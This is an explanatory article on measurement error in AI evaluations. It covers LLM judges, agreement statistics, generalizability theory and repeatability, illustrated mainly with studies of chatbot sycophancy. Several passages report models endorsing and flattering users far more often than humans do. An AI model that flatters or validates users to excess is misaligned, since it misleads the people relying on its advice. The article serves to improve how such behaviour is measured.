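# Measurement precision and instrument limits in evaluating AI behaviour

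## What the measuring instrument is when AI behaviour is graded

An evaluation of AI behaviour measures how often, or how strongly, an AI system does something, such as refusing a request, inventing a fact or flattering the user. The evaluator gives the system a set of prompts or tasks (the items) and records what it does. A grader then turns each record into a verdict or a score. The grader may be a person, a language model instructed to score other systems' output (an LLM judge) or an automatic check such as a test program. The published result is usually an average of many verdicts or scores.

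That average depends on the measuring instrument as well as on the system being tested. The instrument includes the test items, the software through which the evaluator reaches the system, the grader and the rule for adding up verdicts. If one chatbot scores 31% for flattery and another 28%, the gap may come from the chatbots or from any part of the instrument.

### From a chatbot's reply to a published percentage

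Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates its user to excess. There is no answer key for deciding whether a given reply does so. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 language models using 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions. An LLM judge identified the replies that explicitly affirmed what the user had done or proposed, and those that explicitly did not. The "action endorsement rate" is the share of affirming replies among these two groups combined. On the advice requests, human respondents endorsed the asker in 39% of cases and the models, on average, in about 87%.

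Error can enter before any model replies, because the items are a sample. The Reddit set includes only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, which fixes the human endorsement rate at 0%, compared with 51% for the models. The human replies to the advice requests came from top-voted Reddit answers and professional columnists. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that this baseline probably reflects American norms.

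The transcript also adds variation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same item can draw a flattering reply on one run and a sober one on the next. In a conversation, whoever plays the user adds further variation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which one language model invents scenarios, a model plays the user, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. One of its tests covers the validation of a user's delusions, a narrow form of sycophancy. The results changed when the developers changed only the model that ran the conversations. In a test for increasing pep, most of these models produced scores that differed by about six points between a chatbot instructed to show the trait and the same chatbot without those instructions. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the difference was one point.

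The judge may misread a reply when giving its verdict, and the result then depends on which verdicts are counted. Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit ones. On the advice requests, that left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027, excluding roughly seven in ten. An 87% endorsement rate on 885 replies is 770 endorsements, which is 25% of all 3,027. Both percentages are correct; they differ because the 25% includes replies without an explicit verdict in the denominator. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues defend the explicit-only rule as the conservative choice and report that their findings held when they also counted implicit affirmation.

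Even the wording of the result can mislead. According to the *Science* paper's abstract, the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and Stanford University (2026) repeats the phrase in its news account. Most readers would take that as a ratio, which would mean the models affirmed users in about 58% of the advice requests. But the study's chart, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, shows individual models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The 49% is therefore a difference in percentage points, and a reader who takes it as a ratio underestimates the models' rate by almost thirty points.

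### What would vary even with a perfect grader

Some of this variation would remain even if the grader never erred. The clearest evidence comes from tests of ability, where grading is nearly mechanical. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently, examines the set-up choices one at a time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, one model's average scores were between 74% and 80% across different prompt templates and randomness settings. The differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, but The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* omits this qualification.

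The agent software, or "scaffold", that gives a model its tools and instructions matters more. On a coding benchmark, changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI found that scores varied most between the companies that host a model and sell access to it. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6's score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from about 80% with some providers to below 40% with others. Part of that gap arises because Epoch counted failed connections as wrong answers in this comparison, which it does not normally do. Flattery evaluations run through the same kinds of software and providers, and an LLM judge may well record an empty or cut-off reply as one without flattery.

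An evaluator can separate the two kinds of variation by keeping one side fixed. Grading the same stored transcripts again shows how much the grader varies. Having the same grader score new transcripts shows the variation from everything upstream combined with the grader's own. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that more items and more runs reduce some of these components but not others, such as the effect of the choice of model or scoring method.

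### Kinds of grader

Mechanical checks are still the most common way to grade language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, 17.1% on LLM judges and 13.0% on human ratings.

Code is usually graded with a unit test, a small program that runs the submitted code and compares its output with the expected output. In a stable environment, the test gives the same result every time, but it misses any fault that its cases do not trigger. A proof checker verifies that each line of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. This leaves almost no room for error about whether the proof is valid, but the checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses the theorem the mathematician intended.

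Flattery has no such test, so evaluators must choose between people and LLM judges. People are slow and expensive, so evaluators tend to use them to check a judge on a small sample. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ranking with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means identical order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The developers had refined the judging instructions using those two models' failures, which favoured both models. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts for each, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well the models judge sycophancy.

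Graders also differ in what they have to decide. In pointwise grading, the grader scores one response on a scale. In pairwise grading, it picks the better, or the more flattering, of two responses. This way it doesn't have to apply a scale consistently, but its choice doesn't show whether either response is flattering at all. The two formats are not interchangeable, though researchers often treat them as if they were. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SummEval, a collection of human ratings of text summaries. The original annotators looked at five summaries side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. Later studies validated LLM judges on the same collection with scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, or with a choice between two summaries.

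### Noise, bias, resolution and repeatability

Suppose a careful panel has settled how flattering three transcripts are on a scale from 1 to 10, and three graders then score each transcript four times. The numbers are invented.

| Transcript | Panel's score | Wavering grader | Harsh grader | Coarse grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3, 5, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Q | 5 | 6, 4, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
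| R | 8 | 8, 9, 7, 8 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

The wavering grader has noise, which is variation in verdicts that does not come from the behaviour. Its scores for one transcript have a standard deviation (the typical distance from their mean) of about 0.8. The errors cancel, so its averages match the panel's exactly. But it has the worst repeatability of the graders, meaning it agrees least with itself on identical material under identical conditions. Real LLM judges also differ in repeatability. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score 50 transcripts five times each, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score, while GPT-5 often did.

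The harsh grader gives a transcript the same score every time, and that score is always two points too high. This is bias, an error in a consistent direction, and repeating the grading doesn't remove it. Bias matters most near a cut-off. *Bloom* reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more; by that rule, the panel finds flattery in one transcript out of three and the harsh grader finds it in two. Such offsets are common between LLM judges. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and systematic differences between providers made up 33.4% of all variation in the scores.

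Resolution is how small a difference an evaluation can detect. The coarse grader uses only the scores 2, 5 and 8, so it gives P and Q the same score. Noise also reduces resolution. If the wavering grader reads P and Q once each, 11 of the 16 possible pairs of readings put them in the right order, four are ties and one reverses them.

Adding points to a scale does not help if graders cannot tell them apart. In *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test scored from 1 to 4, two LLM judges matched the human score exactly in 72% and 78% of cases and came within one point in 98%. On the sycophancy items of *PersistBench* (2026), the judge matched the human score exactly in 27 of 50 cases and came within one point in 42. A one-point difference on a single transcript therefore carries little information in either test.

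### Agreement corrected for chance

Most studies check a grader by counting how often it agrees with another. The count flatters both when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Take two graders who each pass 80 of 100 transcripts:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **A fails** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 transcripts. But two graders who handed out 80% passes at random, without reading anything, would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

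κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both graders had passed half the transcripts and still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations, shows how far raw agreement and kappa can differ. Its LLM judge and the lead researcher agreed on sycophancy in 94.7% of the 19 test transcripts, with a kappa of 0.64. The published figures correspond to 17 transcripts that both coded as sycophantic, one that both coded as non-sycophantic and one on which they disagreed. If the judge had coded the one agreed non-sycophantic transcript as sycophantic, raw agreement would have fallen to 89.5% and kappa to just below zero. A sample this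 small and lopsided provides almost no evidence about whether the judge can recognise a reply without sycophancy.

Kappa also depends on how fine-grained the grader's question is. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, three authors and an LLM judge reached kappas of 0.90 to 0.93 on whether an answer was sycophantic. On the type of drift in the model's reasoning, kappas were only 0.28 to 0.48, and agreement among the authors alone was no higher.

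Two graders can also agree and both be wrong. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two LLM judges to screen AI tutors' replies. Its authors then reviewed 100 random cases on which the judges agreed and overturned 10 that both judges had passed.

### A steady score can measure the wrong thing

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is how well it measures what its users think it measures. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. A grader that marked every reply containing a compliment as sycophantic would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would flag a chatbot that praises good work before correcting a mistake and miss one that endorses a terrible plan without a compliment.

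In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a judge model score 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models on separate scales for sycophancy and refusal, voting three times on each. The votes agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (in a version for more than two ratings). But the pass-or-fail verdict that Keough derived from the refusal scale explained only 29% of the variance in the same judge's sycophancy scores. A chatbot can decline a request and still flatter the person who made it. Keough worked alone and checked the judge with a panel made up largely of relatives, so the exact percentage should be treated with caution, but a safety test that records only refusals misses much of the flattery.

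A score may also capture the behaviour without supporting the conclusion people draw from it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions with or without a chatbot's advice. According to LLM ratings of the conversations, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet on average its advice drew opposing choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect, so the ratings did measure something that matters to decisions, but they were not enough on their own to establish that the chatbot made anyone's decisions more extreme.

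### Benchmarks as instruments

The terms "precision" and "resolution" came to AI evaluation from metrology, the science of measurement. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued that a benchmark is an instrument whose precision and resolution should be reported with every result. Metrology has no concept of validity, so they took it from psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits.

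The worked case was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. The ratings of a single pair had an average standard deviation of 1.7. In a test of the list's resolution, new raters saw two word pairs at a time and judged which was more similar, or whether they were equal. Their answers matched the order of the original scores 95% of the time only when those scores were at least 1.8 apart, and about 46% of all comparisons within the list are closer than that. Four published systems correlated with the average human ratings at 0.74 to 0.84. When each system was compared with each rater separately, the correlations varied so much that no two systems differed significantly. That last result is weaker than it looks, because the test treated the raters as a new group for each system. The same people's ratings were used for all four, so a paired comparison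 would have been more sensitive.

Practice has moved slowly since. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) called for a discipline of "model metrology" and described the exchange of knowledge between existing evaluation communities as scattershot. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks that appeared up to 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Newer work does more. *Bloom* shows the spread over three repetitions of each test, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) checks, as psychometricians do, whether tests of one ability correlate with each other more than with tests of another. Evaluations still report resolution less often. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, estimates it for a hard mathematics test using a toy model. In that model, a score of 50% fixes a system's place on a general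 capability index to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95%, near the test's ceiling, fixes it only to within 4.

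## The smallest difference a graded evaluation can show

In 1888 the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth published "The Statistics of Examinations", in which he estimated how much a candidate's result depended on which examiner happened to mark the paper. He developed the argument further in 1890. Edgeworth assumed that when equally competent examiners mark the same work, their marks scatter around a central value, as repeated readings of a star's position do. He could therefore treat the differences between examiners as error and estimate its size.

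Later trials found the error to be large. In one, 14 experienced examiners re-marked 15 school-certificate scripts that had all received the same moderate mark, and gave them more than 40 different marks, according to *Chance of Pass*, a 1935 news report by the United Press Association. The statistician Karl Pearson recalled in *Statistical Investigations* that examiners for the London matriculation differed far more in history, languages and literature than in the sciences. He concluded that a candidate's chance of passing depended largely on which examiner received the paper.

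Many AI evaluations use a single LLM judge to score every system. If the judge is equally harsh on all of them, this lowers their scores but does not change their ranking. But a judge can also favour one system over another. For example, a judge biased towards bullet points will score a chatbot that uses them a little higher on item after item, and this error does not cancel out.

### Splitting a score into its sources

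Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates these errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains the idea behind it. Evaluators usually want to know how a system would do across all the items and judges they might have used, rather than how it did with particular ones on a particular day. The actual test uses only a sample of those possible items and judges.

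The theory writes each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + system + item + grader + (system by item) + (system by grader) + (item by grader) + residual

The system term is the real difference that the evaluation is meant to measure. The item term covers items on which every system scores high, and the grader term covers graders who are harsh or lenient with everyone. A system-by-item effect arises when, say, one chatbot flatters people about their poetry but not about their finances. The bullet-point judge is a system-by-grader effect. The residual is everything else, including changes from one run to the next.

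Suppose two systems answer the same items and the same graders score both. The item, grader and item-by-grader terms are then identical in the two averages and disappear when one average is subtracted from the other. The other effects remain. Write S for the variance between systems, I for system by item, G for system by grader and R for the residual. With n items and k graders, each giving one verdict per item:

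error variance = I/n + G/k + R/(n × k)

reliability coefficient = S / (S + error variance)

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 is there because both systems' averages contain error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Error alone would rarely produce an observed gap larger than the minimum detectable difference. If the real gap is exactly that size, the observed gap will exceed that threshold only about half the time, because error shrinks the observed gap as often as it widens it. For an 80% chance of exceeding it, the real gap must be about 1.43 times the minimum detectable difference.

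The reliability coefficient depends on which systems are in the test. Adding one terrible chatbot increases S, which raises the coefficient even if the grading is no better. The minimum detectable difference does not contain S, so it is a more direct way to tell whether a gap of 0.2 points is more than measurement error.

### Why more items stop helping

With one grader (k = 1), the error variance is I/n + G + R/n. As n grows, I/n and R/n shrink towards zero, but G stays the same. The grader's preference for one system is the same on every item, so averaging over more items only measures that preference more precisely. The reliability coefficient therefore rises towards a ceiling of S/(S + G), and the minimum detectable difference falls towards a floor of 1.96 × √(2G).

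In an invented example with a scale from 0 to 5, the system-by-grader variance is the smallest at 0.03, compared with 0.09 between systems, 0.60 for system by item and 0.90 for the residual.

| Design | Verdicts per system | Error variance | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 100 items | 100 | 0.0450 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 1 grader, 3,000 items | 3,000 | 0.0305 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
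| 1 grader, unlimited items | unlimited | 0.0300 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 5 graders, 100 items | 500 | 0.0138 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 5 graders, 600 items | 3,000 | 0.0073 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

For the second row, the error variance is 0.60/3,000 + 0.03 + 0.90/3,000 = 0.0305. Collecting thirty times as many verdicts reduces the detectable difference from 0.59 to 0.48, and adding more items would barely reduce it further. Two systems drawn at random from this population typically differ by about 0.42 points, so one grader could not reliably distinguish a typical pair. Five graders on 100 items can detect a smaller difference with a sixth of the verdicts.

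Adding graders also has a limit. If the 100 items stay fixed, I/n remains at 0.006 and the detectable difference cannot fall below 0.21. Evaluators using generalizability theory therefore estimate the variances in a pilot, then put candidate designs into the formulas to see what each would achieve. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that adding graders helps more when system-by-grader variance dominates, and adding items helps more when system-by-item variance does.

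The pilot needs several graders. With only one, no statistical method can tell a better system from one the grader happens to favour. Whether that favour counts as error depends on the claim. If a company only wants to know which chatbot a particular judge model rates higher, the model's tendency to favour one is part of the answer. But a claim that one chatbot is better, or more flattering, has to hold for other competent judges too.

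### How high the ceiling is for real benchmarks

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated these variances from 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 language models, each under three prompt configurations. Nine LLM judges each scored the replies three times, from 0 to 5, under one general rubric. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three widely used sets of open-ended requests, and from a set Anand built from the items on which systems' scores differed most. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, real differences between systems made up less than 5% of the variance in scores.

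| Item set | Minimum detectable difference (1 judge of 9, 30 items) | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge estimate | Judges needed for 0.8, six-judge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened items | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

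A reliability of 0.8 is a conventional threshold, and the judge counts assume 30 items with three runs of each verdict. To study disagreement between judges, Anand included among the nine a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind that much published work relied on, and a second copy of one judge reached through a different provider. The other six, all current models, are the main panel. With those six, a single judge can pass 0.8 on three of the four item sets. On MT-Bench a single judge falls just short, but the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it remains uncertain whether one current judge could pass there. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends heavily on which judges the evaluator accepts.

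The formula predicts that averaging k judges divides the system-by-judge variance by k. Anand tested this by combining judges at random into pairs and threes, and the variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the prediction. The judges have to be different models, because the two copies of one model produced at most 5% of the disagreement found between distinct current models. A panel of copies would mostly repeat one judge's preferences.

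The detectable difference in raw points is useful for checking a gap on one benchmark, but it is misleading for ranking benchmarks against each other because scores spread more widely on some benchmarks than on others. The screened items have the largest detectable difference in raw points, at 1.24, but systems' average scores on them spread over 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to the standard deviation between systems, the detectable difference is smaller for the screened items (1.77) than for MT-Bench (2.67).

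Closely matched models are harder to separate than the table suggests. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, the share of variance due to differences between systems fell to 2.8% on MT-Bench and 1.9% on the screened items. The share was still 15.7% on Arena-Hard, though that estimate is based on 17 items. Adjacent models in the true top ten were about 0.01 points apart, and a single judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Much of the variation also comes from the prompt configurations. Counting only differences between the 14 underlying models lowers MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404.

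The grading instructions can matter as much as the number of judges. Anand graded the MT-Bench prompts again using the benchmark's own template, its scale of 1 to 10 and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, items and judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. (The six-judge figure in the table is also 0.798, by coincidence.) Converted to a 0–5 scale, the minimum detectable difference at 30 items fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Most of the improvement therefore came from systems' scores spreading further apart, with a modest drop in error. Anand changed the template, scale and reference answers together, so the experiment cannot show which of them was responsible.

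The same comparison shows how unstable the number of items needed becomes when the target reliability is near the ceiling. Before Anand restricted both versions to their common material, MT-Bench's own protocol had a ceiling of 0.804, and one judge needed 860 items to reach 0.8. Afterwards the ceiling was 0.798, so no number of items was enough. A second judge makes less difference when the target is further below the ceiling. For a reliability of 0.75, one judge needs 77 items and two judges need 30.

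### Published improvements against the floor

Anand also collected the improvements that published papers claimed on benchmarks with LLM judges. Sixty were on scales that Anand could convert to 0–5, and their median was 0.28 points. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17. All 17 were below 0.54, the minimum detectable difference Anand calculated for one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 items.

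This comparison is harsher than necessary because the 0.54 floor comes from the nine-judge panel and the general rubric, which both raise it. If the variance between systems stayed at the 0.044 that Anand found on MT-Bench, the six-judge ceiling of 0.798 would imply a floor of about 0.29 with unlimited items. Some of the 17 improvements might exceed that, but the typical one would not. An improvement below the floor may still be real, but a different choice of judge or items could have produced a gap that small without any real difference between the systems.

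Anand puts 60% to 73% of the full set of 60 below the floor, depending on which public benchmark is used to set the floor, and treats this as an upper bound. Most of the 60 came from one-off tests whose floors nobody has measured. The study is a single-author preprint whose data are available only on request, and its main panel covers only two vendors' model families. The exact ceilings may not hold for a broader panel.

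Higher reliability does not make the verdicts correct either. Anand expanded a test on SummEval, the collection of rated summaries, from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the judges still shared errors, and their rank correlation with a panel of three experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Intervals that mislead more as data grow

To report uncertainty, evaluators usually resample the items and calculate a confidence interval. This leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the judge. In Anand's data, these intervals had half-widths of 0.34 to 0.49 points, while the true detectable differences with a single judge were 0.58 to 1.24 points.

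The omission matters more in large evaluations. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing simulated evaluations that used one prompt wording, one judge and one temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each choice shifts the average score by the same amount regardless of the number of items. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the usual interval contained it 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000.

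Coverage collapses in the simulation because more data make the interval narrower without correcting its centre. The three choices together typically shift the average by about 0.23 points, while the interval extends about 0.15 points either side of the average with 20 items and about 0.015 with 2,000. When Messing varied the prompt wording and included that variation in the calculation, coverage was about 52%. Adding several judges brought it to about 84%, and adding several temperatures as well brought it to the intended level.

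Messing set the three shifts to similar sizes to make each step visible, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism rather than a typical evaluation. Results on the real datasets were milder and more varied. For ratings of political ideology, the usual intervals had 49% coverage, compared with 93% when the calculation included the other sources of variance. For safety verdicts, the figures were 80% and 93%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers, the usual intervals for each model's average still had 93% coverage, because prompt wording had little effect on two of the three models.

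Messing's intervals are for the level of a score, such as the share of replies that are safe. A judge's general harshness causes an error in that level, but the error cancels when the same judge grades both systems in a comparison, as in Anand's calculations. The harshness of the prompt wording cancels in the same way. The formula for comparing systems leaves out both errors, so someone who claims that a chatbot flatters users in fewer than 5% of replies needs a wider interval than that formula gives.

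Adding items can still be the right way to improve precision. In the safety study, three judges classified 141 replies, and 44% of the variance came from disagreement over which particular replies were safe. This disagreement averages out over items. Messing calculated that doubling the items would cut the variance of the overall safety rate by 38.7%, while relying on a single judge would increase it by 106%. Prompt wording contributed little to the variance, so rewriting the instructions would have done little to reduce it.

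A small pilot can often identify the main sources of variance. For the ideology ratings, a pilot with 30 items, three prompt wordings and three judges cost $16 per grading method and found the same main sources as a full run costing $75. However, it underestimated the variance of the final average by 25.5%. The pilot was also a subset of the full data, which makes agreement between the two more likely.

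### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

So far the graders have scored one response at a time. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a law of comparative judgment that helps to explain why choosing between two responses may be easier. Thurstone assumed that the perceived quality of a thing varies from one look to the next around an average. A judge who compares A with B picks whichever seems better at that moment:

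probability of choosing A = Φ[(a − b) / √(s² + t² − 2rst)]

Here a and b are the average perceived qualities, s and t are the standard deviations of the perceptions, and r is the correlation between them. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose A is better by half a point and both standard deviations are 1 point. If the two perceptions vary independently, the judge chooses A 64% of the time. If their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because the judge is in a severe mood for both, this rises to 79%, because the shared part of the error affects A and B equally and cancels when they are compared.

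British examination boards have used the same reasoning. *An investigation of standard maintaining in GCSE English using a rank-ordering method* describes the usual meetings, at which judges set grade boundaries by comparing each script with a mental picture of a script at a given grade, such as an A. That picture may differ between judges, and ranking scripts against each other removes the need for it. *Monitoring and investigating comparability* also covers both methods. In one, examiners hold a standard in their minds as a yardstick, and in the other, called "Thurstone pairs", they compare scripts directly.

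Anand tested pairwise grading on 12 systems. Four judges compared each system's replies to 24 items with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, twice in each presentation order. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1), and one judge with 24 items reached a reliability of 0.93. Anand concludes that the low ceilings occur with pointwise rubrics, not with LLM judges in general.

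The 0.986 is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to far newer models, and their win rates against the baseline ran from 10% to 87%. Such a wide range raises any reliability coefficient. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974, but the lower end of one interval fell to 0.824. Anand points out that 0.824 is still above pointwise ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798. However, it is below the other three pointwise ceilings for the six current judges (0.829, 0.918 and 0.929). The choice of judges and systems could therefore explain part of the advantage.

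Pairwise grading also introduces position bias, a preference for a response because of where it appears. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Anand found 53 published improvements in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points, so the bias from using only one order could be larger than the typical improvement. Averaging the two orders corrects for this bias, but the minimum detectable difference is still large. With one judge, it was 19.1 points at 30 items, 10.1 at Arena-Hard's usual 500 and 9.8 at AlpacaEval 2's usual 805. By these figures, 37 of the 53 improvements (70%) were too small to detect with one judge, and 27 (51%) were too small with two.

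Anand attributes this to small effects measured over a few hundred items, not to the ceiling, but the study's own variances suggest otherwise. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so the smallest detectable difference with unlimited items is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points. At 805 items, one judge has almost reached that limit, and more items would barely help. The reliability coefficient is high despite this limit because the systems were so far apart. The 9.2-point figure is uncertain because it rests on four judges. When the tested system always came first, the variance was only 0.00034, which would give a limit of 5.1 points.

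Messing's comparison of the two formats need not contradict Anand's, because they measured different things. In Messing's study, three judges assessed the political slant of texts, and judge-related variance made up 14.5% of the total under a rating scale and 49.7% under pairwise choice. Messing was studying differences between items, and most of this variance came from judges' general tendencies and their disagreements about particular items. Both cancel when the same judges compare systems on the same items. Anand measured whether judges favour particular systems, and judges can agree on that while disagreeing about many individual texts. The two formats in Messing's study also asked somewhat different questions, so the difference in variance cannot be attributed to pairwise grading alone.

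### The choice of grading scale

Evaluators who keep pointwise grading must choose a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the scale's range, not the number of distinct scores available.

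Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853 on a coefficient where 1 means identical scores. It was 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The average gap between the two scores, in the same order, was 11.1%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the range. These differences are small, and the ranking of the scales varied with the task. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench (0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5) and on 0–100 for a test of sentence similarity.

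The task mattered much more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the six models' average score had a reliability of 0.969 for sentence similarity but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. The human panel reached 0.899 and 0.930 on the same two benchmarks. Pooling all six benchmarks gave the models 0.944, which hides their low reliability on the open-ended tasks for which evaluators most need a judge. In this study, reliability means consistent scoring of individual items, so a scale that brings models closer to people on single items may not best separate two chatbots' averages.

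A judge may apply its criteria differently when only the scoring range changes. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and checked whether they matched. The scores nearly matched for sentence similarity, with an average agreement above 0.9. On MT-Bench, average agreement was 0.740, and agreement for the smallest model, Mistral-7B, was 0.479. Converting a result from a 10-point scale to a 5-point scale by arithmetic, as Anand had to do with the published improvements, therefore assumes that judges score consistently across scales, which they often don't on open-ended tasks.

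A scale with few points is a separate problem. In Messing's simulations, rating scales recovered the true order of items about as well as pairwise comparison when judges were well calibrated and had seven or more points, at roughly a third of the cost per item. With three to five points, or with judges who crowded their scores around the middle, pairwise comparison did better. The simulations gave both formats equal noise and assumed that the evaluator had already dealt with position bias. In the ideology study, judges still chose the second response 66% of the time after Messing balanced the order.

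## Whether the same grader gives the same verdict twice

A grader may score the same stored reply differently the second time. This inconsistency is part of the residual in the formulas for comparing systems.

An evaluator measures an LLM judge's repeatability by sending the same request again in a fresh session, so the first verdict cannot influence the second. With a human grader, the evaluator hides the first labels and waits before asking for new ones. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a paper on human evaluation of machine translation, annotators marked the same documents again two months later. This test-retest method takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that the extra work can also make annotators tired and careless.

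### The repeatability coefficient

The repeatability coefficient expresses a grader's consistency in points on the grading scale:

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × within-item standard deviation

The within-item standard deviation is the typical spread of a grader's scores for one unchanged item. Multiplying it by about 2.77 gives the repeatability coefficient. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, two of the grader's scores for the same item will differ by no more than this coefficient 95% of the time. The formula has the same form as the one for the minimum detectable difference, but it leaves out errors from the choice of items and graders.

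In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) had an OpenAI model grade 296 students' 60-point exams five times each. A student's total had a standard deviation of 1.92 points across runs, which gives a repeatability coefficient of 5.3 points. Two runs typically differed by 2.2 points, enough to move a student across a pass mark. The reliability coefficient for a single run was still 0.967, because scores varied far more between students than between runs.

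Most of the errors in marking individual parts cancelled when the marks were added up. The exam had 46 parts, and the mark for one part had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The standard deviation of the totals was 1.92 points, close to the roughly 1.7 expected if the errors were independent (0.25 × √46) and far below the 11.5 expected if they had all pointed the same way (0.25 × 46).

### What averaging repeated runs removes

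Averaging independent runs divides random error by the square root of the number of runs. Averaging five runs of the chemistry grader would lower its repeatability coefficient from 5.3 points to 2.4. Halving the coefficient takes four runs, and cutting it to a quarter takes 16.

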